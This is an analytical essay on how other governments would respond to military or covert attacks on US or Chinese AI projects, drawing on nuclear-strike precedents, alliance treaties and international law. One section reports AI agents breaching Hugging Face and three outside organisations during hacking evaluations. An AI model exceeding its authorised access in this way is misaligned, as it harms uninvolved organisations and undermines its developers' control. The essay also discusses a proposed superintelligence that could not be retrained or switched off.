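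If the finding about condemnation is right, other states should not expect to prevent an attack on an AI project by saying they would object. But some leaders in Fuhrmann's own case histories did worry about condemnation. India planned in the 1980s to destroy a Pakistani enrichment plant, and held back partly because officials feared "the international community would condemn us". George W. Bush wrote that bombing Syria without warning or justification would create "severe blowback". Counting serious plans together with actual attacks may hide this effect, because a leader who drops a planned attack for fear of criticism is counted much like one who goes ahead.

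Most of the attacks in the data also took place during wars already under way. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941: Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They thought an attack on Iran less likely than the media implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel attacked Iran in 2025. The forecast was wrong, but the theory behind it held up better, because the two countries had exchanged missile fire in 2024.

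Fuhrmann found that governments had sometimes considered attacking nuclear sites in states that already had the bomb. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, for example. The only such attack he reports came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the Gulf War and missed. Ukraine's attacks on Yandex also hit a nuclear-armed state, but Russia had been trying to conquer Ukraine for more than four years.

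Fuhrmann adds that none of the states attacked before they had nuclear weapons was a democracy. His survey therefore contains no example of how the world reacts to the bombing of a democracy's nuclear programme. This limits the comparison with AI, because most of the largest AI sites are in the United States.

Studying attacks that states decided against, such as those on China and North Korea, corrects some of this bias. Bennett, discussing how to study the risk of nuclear war, recommends comparing close calls with cases in which leaders never seriously considered using the bomb. He also warns that any list of close calls will be incomplete because governments keep so much of the evidence secret. Still, the known close calls suggest that states avoid the attacks they expect to bring the most trouble. A strike on a well-connected great power would probably bring the attacker more trouble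 than any of the attacks that states have carried out.

### How an AI project differs

Osirak supplied nothing to people outside Iraq. Millions of people in other countries may use an AI developer's products every day, so an attack that interrupted service would harm them immediately. This would tend to turn foreign companies and publics against the attacker. The effect would be weaker if the developer served its customers from other sites, or if the attack destroyed only an unfinished model that nobody was using.

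Civilian use did not protect nuclear sites in the past. Iran was building a plant at Bushehr with West German help to produce electricity when Iraq bombed it in the 1980s. An attacker could also argue that a civilian data centre can serve an army. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says that rivals will plausibly target data centres that train and run military AI, and that many communities already resent data centres. People who have campaigned against a data centre because of its demand for water and electricity may not be very sorry to lose it, though a missile strike could still alarm them.

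Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments see AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. The second claim became weaker in 2026, when Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres and governments said little about the choice of target. But all three were at war, and nobody knows whether governments would react as mildly to a first attack in peacetime.

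**The lack of a treaty** is the difference that would hurt the attacker most. Other governments responded mildly to the attacks on Syria and Iran partly because both countries had violated nuclear obligations. No international treaty forbids a country to train a more capable AI system, so the attacker could not say that it was enforcing a rule the target had accepted. It would have to argue that the target's project was dangerous even though it was legal.

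AI also has no inspectorate like the IAEA, whose findings counted against Israel in 1981 and against Syria in 2011. The lack of one could help either side, because no neutral official could vouch for an AI developer or confirm the attacker's accusations. Governments would therefore be more likely to believe whichever side they already depended on.

Uncertainty about the threshold also makes an attack harder to justify. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. AI improves in many small steps, which is why MAIM's critics complain about unclear red lines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of a red line against training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. The developer might discover that ability only after training the model, and a foreign government might hear about it later still. *Refining MAIM*,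 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety research group, points to the assumption that somebody can watch for a particular level of progress and stop it there. An attacker would have to persuade other states that this level existed and that the target had been close to it.

After a visible disaster, such as a model helping someone shut down hospitals across several countries, outsiders would not need a technical definition to see the danger. The attacker would then have a much better case, but an attack might come too late to prevent much.

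**If the target has nuclear weapons**, other governments are more likely to try to stop the fighting quickly and leave the question of blame until later. An ally that might have tolerated a raid on Syria would worry much more about one on a state that could destroy its cities. It would have more reason to close its bases to the attacker and to call for restraint on both sides. Such a call wouldn't necessarily mean that it opposed the attack, because a government that accepted the attacker's reasons might still be terrified of what could follow.

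Enriched uranium is hard to replace, whereas a trained model can survive in copies, some of which a rival or criminal group might already have stolen. In a RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) writes that once one developer has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware, software and knowledge improve. His model concerns export controls and access rules, which he expects to delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not contain it permanently. Falling costs would also weaken the effect of an attack over time. Other governments would be asked to risk a major war for a benefit that shrank every year, which makes them more likely to oppose the attack.

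The difference that helps an attacker most is that an AI project's developers might lose control of their system, which would endanger other countries too. A neighbour of Israel could be quite sure that Iraq's bomb would not be aimed at it, but no country could be as sure that it was safe from an AI system that nobody controlled.

Bombing a data centre also releases no radiation, whereas bombing a reactor could. The Republic of Agora (2025) warns that contamination from a damaged nuclear facility might reach a third country and widen the conflict. With an AI project, if the attacker is right about the risk of lost control, the danger to neighbouring countries comes from leaving the project alone.

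But outsiders would have to believe the attacker, and they would have good reason to ask whether it was running a similar project. A government that had stopped its own training first would be far more convincing than one that bombed its rival and kept training. An attack might also make a loss of control more likely, because frightened developers hurrying to rebuild may spend less time on safety.

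### When nobody ordered the intrusion

A government that discovers a break-in at an AI company cannot assume that another government was behind it. Wildeford and Delaney asked whom a state should punish if a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator attacked it, and something close to this happened in July 2026.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to its technical report on the incident. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

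For those four days, an outsider could easily have suspected a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI cleared the matter up because it could examine what its own agents had done. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company and the victim had been an American AI developer, Washington and every other government would have had to decide whether to believe Beijing's explanation.

Such incidents encourage third parties to wait, because an accused state might be innocent but unable to prove it. Allies would have a respectable reason to delay sanctions until somebody had investigated, though the victim might see the delay as abandonment.

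### How much time an attack would buy

Third parties would have to weigh these risks against the time an attack gained. Experience with nuclear programmes suggests that this might not be much. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that the peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. The wartime attacks were less successful, often because the attacker missed or did not know where the important facilities were.

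Estimates of how long a strike delays a programme can vary widely, even for the same attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cites reports that a classified US intelligence assessment put the delay from the June 2025 strikes on Iran at only a few months. Soon afterwards, a Pentagon spokesman claimed it was one to two years.

The most detailed public estimate for AI comes from a computer model of how much later the United States or China would reach superintelligence if physical attacks destroyed different shares of its AI hardware. The model assumes that each country's supply of hardware would otherwise grow as forecast, and that more computing power speeds up improvements in software. It also assumes that the attacked country keeps racing and pays whatever it costs to rebuild.

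Extensive attacks delay superintelligence by very roughly one to five years. If the attack comes during the last year before superintelligence, none of the scenarios delays it by more than three years. Destroying 90% of existing computing power once makes surprisingly little difference, because so much new hardware arrives each year. Sustained attacks on replacement hardware have a much larger effect, but they would amount to a long war.

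The country under attack could also recover some of the lost time by nationalising its surviving computing power. In the model, its government gives nine-tenths of that power to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research. That nearly cancels the delay from one of the larger attacks. After a smaller attack, the leading company could end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked.

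These results depend heavily on the assumption that AI will rapidly improve its own software. If progress is slower, the target would take longer to make up for lost hardware, but the attacker would also have less reason to hurry. The assumption that money would be available to rebuild probably makes the estimated delay too short, because investors may not want to fund another expensive building after an attack. Governments might pay instead, particularly if the attack convinced them that AI was worth fighting over.

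*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of about one to two years. By that rule of thumb, a country that lost 90% of its hardware, a tenfold reduction, would be set back about one to two years if the loss lasted, and less if it rebuilt quickly. This roughly agrees with the model, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because the essay was comparing two countries' resources, not estimating the effects of war.

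An early attack would cause a longer delay, and in this respect AI projects closely resemble nuclear programmes. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the attacks that worked came well before a nuclear threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least support. The AI model has the same problem, because an early strike does more damage to a project's future but comes when there is less evidence that the project will ever be dangerous.

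A short delay also makes help harder to obtain. Success was worth 100 in the earlier calculation. If success only delays the problem by two years, a partner might value it at 50. Help that raises the chance of success by 0.5 would then be worth 25, and after subtracting the 38 in net losses from helping, the partner would be 13 worse off. The same help left the partner 12 better off when success seemed likely to solve the problem.

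The attacker might have to strike again, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* questions whether it could keep doing so as its rival learned to block each method. It would also have to ask its partners for support again, after they had seen how the first attack had harmed them. Their public statements would matter more too, because endorsing the first attack would encourage a second, while condemning it might help prevent one. Governments therefore could not assume that the rival's project would be delayed regardless of what they said.

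## An attack between the United States and China, worked through in both directions

Suppose the United States fires conventional missiles at two or three Chinese data centres because it believes a company there is close to AGI, or China does the same to a campus in Texas. In either case, the attacker admits the strike at once, the two countries are not yet at war, and outsiders have no proof of how close the project was to AGI. No government has announced what it would do, so the forecasts below about particular countries are inferences from their interests, treaties and past conduct.

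The two cases differ because the two countries have different ties to other states. The United States has dozens of treaty allies, many of which also trade heavily with China. China's only treaty ally is North Korea, but many countries that buy from China or supply it would struggle without that trade.

### Two studies of a war over Taiwan

The closest research is CNAS's *Regional and Global Responses to a Taiwan Contingency* (2025), on how other states would respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Jacob Stokes, who later wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, and three colleagues judge each state by its geopolitical interests, values and material power, and sort states into four groups.

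Japan and the Philippines host American forces and would be the most exposed to Chinese retaliation. South Korea, Australia and India are farther away but would have to consider their later relations with Washington. In the rest of South-East Asia, Thailand and Singapore have defence ties to the United States, while China might make requests of Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. The other countries in the region would stay carefully neutral. Europe could do little militarily, and the developing world would probably side with China.

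CNAS thinks other states probably wouldn't help Taiwan unless Taiwan fought hard and the United States intervened on a large scale. It also expects each government's choice to depend heavily on what the others do. This is probably partly because a country that acts alone faces all of China's retaliation. In 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese", Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods. Twenty countries acting together would be harder to punish, but each would have to believe that the others would act too.

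CNAS's *Whither the Coalition?* (2026) examines whether Singapore, India and Germany would join American sanctions on China over Taiwan. Drawing on interviews with people from all three countries, it concludes that Washington could not count on any of them. Singapore and Germany had sanctioned Russia over Ukraine, but China is far more central to the world economy and better able to retaliate. Interviewees from all three countries disliked the idea of sanctioning China in advance as a deterrent. Their countries' relations with the United States had worsened since President Trump returned to office, and they doubted that his administration was committed to Taiwan.

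The finding most relevant to AI, from CNAS, is that willingness to join sanctions would rapidly disappear if Taiwan seemed to have provoked the crisis. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre in peacetime, it would plainly have started the conflict, so its allies should be even less willing to help than they would be over Taiwan.

The forecast about developing countries applies less well to a Chinese strike on the United States. Many of them accept Beijing's view that Taiwan is part of China, which makes Chinese force there easier to excuse. That view would not excuse a missile strike on Texas, so some governments that would back Beijing over Taiwan might stay silent.

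### If the United States attacked a Chinese project

China can do a lot of damage to a third country without firing at it. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. When it began requiring export licences for some of them in April 2025, car factories in several countries ran short and some stopped production.

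China has also punished other countries for quarrels that were mainly with the United States. When South Korea accepted an American missile-defence battery in 2017, China cut off tour groups to South Korea and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets run by Lotte, the company that had given up a golf course for the site. China took no comparable action against American companies.

In the table, the economic figures are approximate and refer to 2024 unless marked. The last two columns are inferences.

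| Third party | Economic tie to China | Main exposure | Likely public answer | Likely private answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A fifth of its trade | American bases; rare earths | Concern; no legal verdict | Anger at not being asked |
| South Korea | A fifth of its exports | American bases; North Korea | Call for restraint on both sides | Refusal to take part |
| Taiwan | Just under a third of exports, with Hong Kong | Blockade or invasion | Near silence | Alarm, with some relief at a weaker China |
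| Australia | A third of goods exports | Joint intelligence sites; iron ore | Sympathy for American aims | Divided |
| Germany, France, Britain | Germany alone: about €250 billion of trade | Factories; rare earths | Regret; France doubts the legality | Fear of losing American help against Russia |
| India | Goods deficit of $99 billion (2024–25) | Border; imported parts | Call for restraint | Some satisfaction |
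| South-East Asia | Nearly $1 trillion of trade | Supply chains; American sites in the Philippines | Mostly neutral; some condemnation | Wish to be left out |
| Gulf states | China is the largest buyer of their oil | American bases and data centres | Call for calm | Worry about losing American attention and weapons |
| Russia | A third of its trade | Nuclear escalation | Condemnation | Interest in a distracted United States |

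Japan has an unusual formal say in how the United States uses its bases there. In 1960 Washington agreed to consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from them, except to defend Japan. Washington could avoid this requirement by using submarines and bombers based in the United States. The B-2s that bombed Iran in June 2025, for example, flew from Missouri. Japan's prime minister could then truthfully say that no attack had come from Japan, but Beijing might not care, because the bases in Japan would still be important in any fighting that followed.

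South Korea has a similar assurance on paper. In a 2006 joint statement, Washington said it respected Seoul's position that it would not be drawn into a regional conflict against the will of the Korean people. But North Korea's 1961 treaty with China obliges each to help the other at once if attacked. An American strike on China would therefore give Kim Jong Un a legal reason to act against American forces in the South, whether or not Beijing wanted him to. He might prefer to stay out of the conflict and ask China for a reward, but Seoul could not be sure of that on the first night.

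Taiwan's position has changed since 1963, when Chiang Ching-kuo asked for help with a commando raid. It now makes the chips that both sides want and lies within easy reach of Chinese missiles. If Chinese leaders wanted to answer an attack on their AI without hitting American soil, they could blockade Taiwan, which would hurt American AI companies more than almost anything else. Taiwan's government also spends much of its diplomacy arguing that big countries must not attack others to get their way, so it would be uncomfortable defending this attack.

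Australia endorsed the attack on Iran within hours, but it would probably be slower to endorse an American attack on China, which buys most of Australia's iron ore, while Iran buys very little from Australia. Still, Australia couldn't easily claim to be uninvolved, because it and the United States share the intelligence base at Pine Gap, which helps American forces detect missiles and collect signals.

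European governments would have reasons to avoid antagonising either side. CNAS describes Germany's export economy as deeply dependent on China, and its government as preoccupied by Russia and the decline of its alliance with Washington. Berlin would want to avoid criticising the United States and to assure Beijing that Germany had nothing to do with the attack. Judging by Europe's caution over Iran, European governments would call for restraint without naming the attacker. India would probably say much the same with less regret. It has fought China on their shared border, but it relies so heavily on Chinese imports that, in CNAS's view, it has few economic ways to pressure Beijing.

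Russia would condemn the attack loudly, but its 2001 treaty with China requires only that the two consult when one of them is threatened. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile early-warning system, so Russia could quietly assist Chinese forces with data or technicians. Moscow would also have to consider that American missiles flying towards China might appear, for a few minutes, to be aimed at Russia.

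### Chinese models and an American request for an embargo

The loss of Chinese AI services would probably cause less anger abroad than the loss of American ones, because several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their models' weights. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its South-East Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. An attack on Chinese data centres would not remove Singapore's copy, though users would lose later versions.

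They might also lose bargaining power. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, put the leading open developers, such as DeepSeek, about half a year behind the best models. As long as the gap stays that small, a country can threaten to switch to open models if American companies treat it badly. Some governments have nonetheless limited their own use of Chinese models. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, as did several South Korean ministries.

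The United States would probably ask its allies for an embargo before it asked for troops. A strike gains time only while the target cannot rebuild, so the United States would want others to withhold chips, machines and materials from China for years. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, writes that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, even though China is the largest source of raw silicon. Liu also gives an example of such leverage weakening: when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in a 2019 trade dispute, South Korea built up its own suppliers. China would have a much stronger motive to do the same after an attack.

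Foreign companies might cooperate with an embargo even if their governments did not. CNAS notes that firms have a strong incentive to obey American sanctions because Washington can use the dollar against them. The dollar also protects the United States from punishment, since a government that sanctioned Washington would put its own banks at risk. Allies that disapproved would more likely refuse a later request, or spend more to reduce their dependence on the United States, than penalize it openly.

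### If China attacked an American project

Far more countries would immediately notice an attack on American AI than one on Chinese AI. China came second to the United States in AI cluster performance in May 2025, with only 15% of the world's total, according to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes most members of the European Union as overwhelmingly dependent on large American companies for cloud services and frontier models, despite their talk of sovereignty. Japan relies on Nvidia and American clouds while investing in Japanese-language models for its government. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full independence in exchange for American AI and investment.

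How much these countries would suffer depends on what the missiles hit. Destroying a site used only for training could leave every customer's service running immediately after the attack. But the United States would then be short of computing power and might give its own armed forces and companies priority, so customers in Frankfurt or Osaka could lose access weeks later.

Nearly all American allies would probably condemn China quickly. They rely on the United States for defence and on its companies for everyday services, and the attack would have killed people in an allied country at peace. China would answer that it had acted in self-defence, or to stop a system that might have escaped control. South-East Asian and Gulf governments that want to keep both powers as partners would probably regret the loss of life and call for talks. The allies' actions after condemning China are much less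 certain, and the treaties let them largely decide for themselves how to respond.

### What the treaties cover

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America is an attack on them all. Each will then assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression* points out the limits of this wording. There must have been an armed attack, all the allies must agree that there was one, and each ally decides for itself what help to give.

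Private ownership of the data centre would not matter. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which used commercial airliners to destroy privately run office towers. Attribution mattered in that case, because the allies' decision on 12 September was conditional on proof that the attack had come from abroad. They confirmed it on 2 October, after American officials had briefed them. The allies then sent help, including radar planes to patrol American skies.

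The Pacific treaties differ more than their similar wording suggests.

| Treaty | Where an attack counts | A data centre in Texas | What an ally must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1949 | Europe or North America | Covered | Assist as it thinks necessary |
| United States–Japan, 1960 | Territory that Japan administers | Not covered | "Act to meet the common danger" |
| United States–South Korea, 1953 | Either country's territory "in the Pacific area" | Doubtful | The same |
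| United States–Philippines, 1951 | Either country's home territory; islands and forces in the Pacific | Probably covered | The same |
| Australia–New Zealand–United States, 1951 | As for the Philippines | Probably covered | The same |

Australia invoked its treaty with the United States after the 2001 attacks on New York and Washington, so it could hardly argue now that Texas is too far from the Pacific for the treaty to apply. Japan has no treaty duty to help after an attack on the American mainland, and its law allows it to fight for an ally only if Japan's survival is at stake. If the United States wanted to strike back from Okinawa, its promise to consult Japan would apply again. Japan would have to decide within hours whether to refuse and offend its protector, or agree and become a target. Canada would have almost no choice about being involved, because it runs the continent's air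 defence jointly with the United States and its officers would be tracking the missiles.

If China attacked an American campus abroad, NATO's duty to respond would depend on where the campus was. The North Atlantic Treaty (United Nations, 1949) extends NATO's promise to some islands and forces but not to members' property on other continents. Article 5 would apply to a strike on American servers in Norway because China would have attacked Norway. If China hit the campus planned for Abu Dhabi, NATO would have no duty to respond, and the Emirates have no mutual defence treaty with the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that concentrating training sites abroad could lead the United States to take on new defence commitments to protect them, and compares this to its dependence on Taiwan's chip factories.

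*AI Security Priorities* points out that the US government has made no clear commitment to protect privately owned frontier AI and has not said how it would respond to an attack on it. Allies therefore can't plan to support an American response.

### When the attack is a cyber attack

Governments have agreed in principle that a cyber attack can count as an armed attack, but have avoided saying when it would. NATO's leaders declared in 2014 that a cyber attack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that many smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. The United States and Australia said in 2011 that their treaty could apply to cyber attacks, and the United States and Japan said the same of theirs in 2019.

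Albania is the only NATO member known to have come close to invoking Article 5 over a cyberattack. In 2022 hackers shut down Albanian government services, and Albania and several allies said the hackers were working for Iran. The prime minister, Edi Rama, considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats.

A cyber attack that set fire to a power station at an AI campus would have a fair chance of counting as an armed attack. One that quietly corrupted a training run probably would not, because it would injure nobody and cause no physical damage, although the developer might lose a billion dollars and six months of work. An ally that wanted to stay out could easily find lawyers to agree that this was theft or vandalism.

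### Allies that share the fear

An ally could condemn a Chinese missile attack on Texas and still fear the American project it targeted. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe how foreign governments might worry that advanced AI would let the United States permanently get its way on everything, and that the United States would use this power to end their independence, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but fear of it could still lead a rival to attack.

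They list three things a foreign government might be unsure about: whether AI can give anyone such power, whether the United States is going to get it, and whether the United States would use it to trample them. Some invented numbers show why China and an ally could agree on the first two and still behave very differently. Suppose both put the chance that such power is possible at 0.3, and the chance that the United States would then get it at 0.6. A Chinese planner who thinks there is an even chance of being trampled arrives at

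0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09.

A German planner who puts that last chance at 0.05 gets 0.009, a tenth as much. A 0.09 chance of losing the country might tempt some governments to take terrible risks, but a 0.009 chance is more of a reason to bargain.

American behaviour can change the ally's estimate. CNAS says tariffs, the war in Iran and threats to allies' sovereignty have helped weaken the alliance system. If the German planner's last figure rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the result would be 0.036, and Berlin would ask for much stronger guarantees.

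Patell and Guest suggest ways for Washington to offer reassurance, including diplomacy, new limits on who can use powerful systems inside the government, and AI models trained to respect other countries' sovereignty. They acknowledge that a penalty that would restrain the United States today might look trivial once it was vastly richer and stronger, and that a sincere promise might not outlast the people who made it. Allies that have watched American policy change sharply from one president to the next know this second problem well.

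### What middle powers could do about it

The simplest course for other states is to pick a side. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war with its rivals. Even then, the junior partner has no defence if the patron turns on it. The paper also predicts that a rival that could see it was losing the race would attack, so a state that had sided with the leader would be allied with the target.

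This may be too bleak, because it assumes that AI alone decides everything. Chatham House considers alignment with a superpower reasonable for some countries and cites the Emirates, which bargained with energy, capital and location. It also describes three other options: specialising in something the superpowers need, pooling resources with other countries, and mixing suppliers to avoid depending on any one. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls middle powers between the two rivals "technological swing states". In an interview introduced by Reed, Leicht proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. Each of these options would change how a country responded to an attack. A government with its own models could criticise Washington more freely, but its data centres might also become targets.

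Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the most drastic plan. Its author, who lives in Britain, argues that middle powers should help the United States beat China and demand continued access to American AI in return. To make the demand credible, they should be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. They should also host data centres for American companies. (Brookings describes the same leverage for host countries, and counts it as a risk to the United States.)

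At a late stage, the plan would give allies "kill switches", some means of destroying American data centres, which they would use if Washington cut off their access after reaching superintelligence. The author credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and mentions putting the data centres somewhere easy to attack as an alternative.

Like MAIM, the proposal would restrain the United States by threatening to wreck its AI. The two differ mainly in who makes the threat and whether Washington has agreed to it. An ally that had spent years asking for a switch could sincerely condemn a Chinese attack, because it wanted the data centres to keep running for its benefit, but it would find it harder to argue that nobody should ever destroy a data centre.

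Giving allies these switches raises serious objections. An American president seems unlikely to give foreigners the power to destroy the country's most valuable industry. Chinese hackers would try to steal or trigger the switches, and an ally could use one by mistake. If several allies held them, each would be a suspect after any unexplained failure. The switches would also protect nobody if the United States kept some data centres secret. The Forethought paper acknowledges that empowering middle powers may make war more likely and speed up the AI race, and that threatening to supply China is far outside what governments now discuss.

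In the second half of the plan, superintelligence would refuse to help the United States crush other countries. This would bind Washington only if no later president could retrain the system, replace it or switch it off. As the author says, Americans might think that insane. Allies worried about losing control of AI would have the same objection.

After a Chinese attack, allied governments would probably support the United States in public and press it in private for access, inspections or a slower pace. They might get less than they hoped for, because a country that has just been bombed isn't usually willing to share its plans.

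### How retaliation would reach other countries

An American attack on China would expose Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Guam to Chinese strikes, because China would want to stop further attacks from American bases there. A Chinese attack on Texas would also expose them, because the United States would want to retaliate from those bases. Iran's attacks on the Gulf states pushed them towards Washington at first. China could hope for a different result, because it can offer to spare a host country that closes its American bases and can keep buying that country's goods.

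China could stop exporting rare earths to every country that backed the United States, and fighting around Taiwan could cut off everyone's supply of advanced chips. CNAS cites an estimate that a war over Taiwan could cost a tenth of the world's economic output. An exchange of strikes that left Taiwan alone would cost much less, but shipping companies and insurers would react before they knew whether the fighting would spread there.

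**Cyber attacks.** In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies including the Danish shipping line Maersk and did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate. American agencies warned in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into American power, water and transport networks to prepare for a crisis. Past attacks may understate the scale of future ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than states hoped strategically, largely because skilled people were scarce. He expects AI to ease that shortage. If two AI powers attacked each other with automated hacking, they could do far more accidental harm to bystanders than Russia did in 2017.

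**Nuclear weapons.** China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It had more than 600 warheads in 2024 by the Pentagon's estimate, and some of its missile bases, radars and communications could be near the targets of an American strike or be mistaken for them. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports an exercise called Azure Dragon, in which a limited nuclear war could grow out of intense conventional fighting over Taiwan. Keay and Peters write for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and recommend a stronger American nuclear force in the region, so the result suits their argument. A few strikes on data centres would also be a smaller start than a war over Taiwan. If the United States took their advice, allies in the region might have to decide whether to host nuclear weapons, and those that did would become more tempting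 targets.

Third parties would have less to fear if an attack achieved little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. An American government whose projects had survived a strike could wait a few weeks before responding, and Japan and South Korea would welcome the extra time.

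### Covert attack in each direction

Secret sabotage would spare other governments most of these choices and the attacker most of the penalties they could impose. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each does better by acting selfishly, so they sabotage each other. Adding the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the rivalry more unstable.

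The RAND model has only two players. To see how third parties could change the outcome, suppose each side scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it scores 5 and its victim scores 0. Each side then does better by sabotaging, scoring 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival sabotages. Now suppose third parties impose a penalty of 3 on any saboteur. A saboteur then scores 2 if its rival holds back and −2 if its rival sabotages, while holding back would still score 3 and 0, so both sides do better by holding back.

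If the sabotage is secret and outsiders have only a 0.3 chance of identifying the saboteur, the expected penalty falls to 0.9. Sabotage then scores 4.1 against 3 in one case and 0.1 against 0 in the other, so it is again the better choice in both. The numbers are invented, but it is fairly generally true that third parties can discourage only the attacks they can trace.

Even when governments have traced a cyberattack to China, the penalties have been small. In July 2021 the United States, Britain, the European Union and others linked hackers in China to a huge break-in through Microsoft's email software. Their statements were unusually well coordinated, but none of these governments sanctioned China over it. If China sabotaged an American training run, the allies would probably issue similar statements. *AI Security Priorities* notes that the US government can usually work out who was behind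 a major cyber operation but finds it harder to produce proof that others will accept. Germany, for example, would be unlikely to impose sanctions based on evidence it couldn't publish.

China would have even more trouble winning support for an accusation against the United States. In 2022 it accused the US National Security Agency of hacking a university, and in 2025 of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, but few other governments backed either complaint. American allies would not want to investigate, and developing countries would have little means of doing so. Beijing might also choose not to disclose a ruined training run, because the details would reveal how advanced its project was.

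This makes covert attack attractive to both countries, and somewhat more so to the United States. If an American operation were exposed, it would still do lasting damage to US relations with allies, especially if investigators found that it had passed through their networks or used intelligence they had shared. Exposure of a Chinese operation would mostly confirm what those allies already believed about China, and would strengthen Washington's case for asking them to stop selling China the machines it needs to make chips.

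## An attack authorised by a treaty or the United Nations

Every attacker described so far acted on its own authority. If a treaty or the UN Security Council had authorised the attack beforehand, other governments would have a legal reason to support it, or at least an excuse for not opposing it.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful whenever carrying it out would be. This is a difficulty for MAIM, which works through threats. The expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) says that it does not advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities and only describes a form of deterrence that may soon exist. A government that adopted MAIM as policy and threatened missile strikes would still need a legal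 basis for the strikes.

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments, including many in the Non-Aligned Movement, take this literally and think a state may not use force in self-defence until an attack has occurred. Others think an older right to forestall an attack survived the Charter, and they usually judge claims to that right by a standard from the 1840s.

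In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. In the long argument that followed, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He said Britain also had to show that its forces had done nothing excessive.

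An attack on an AI project that has harmed nobody does not qualify as self-defence, whether the law requires an actual armed attack or only an imminent one. No armed attack has occurred, and a training run that lasts for months leaves plenty of time for deliberation. In 2004 a panel advising the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack, but said that a state worried about a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council.

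### The best legal case for an attack

A defender of the attack would argue that "imminent" should refer to the last chance to prevent a disaster, not to the number of hours before it happens. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed something like this in 2012, mainly for attacks by armed groups. He said governments should consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and whether they would have another chance to stop it. The British and Australian attorneys general adopted his approach in 2017.

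Suppose a government has documents showing that its rival intends to use superintelligence to disarm it. The attack might take minutes, and nobody could stop it once the system was running. The training run would then be the government's last chance to defend itself, but under Webster's test it would have to wait until defence was impossible.

This argument depends mostly on the documents, because Bethlehem's factors concern an attack that somebody means to carry out. If a dangerous capability were enough, two countries racing to build superintelligence would each have a right to bomb the other. Even with convincing documents, the attacker would probably persuade only states that already accept a broad view of imminence.

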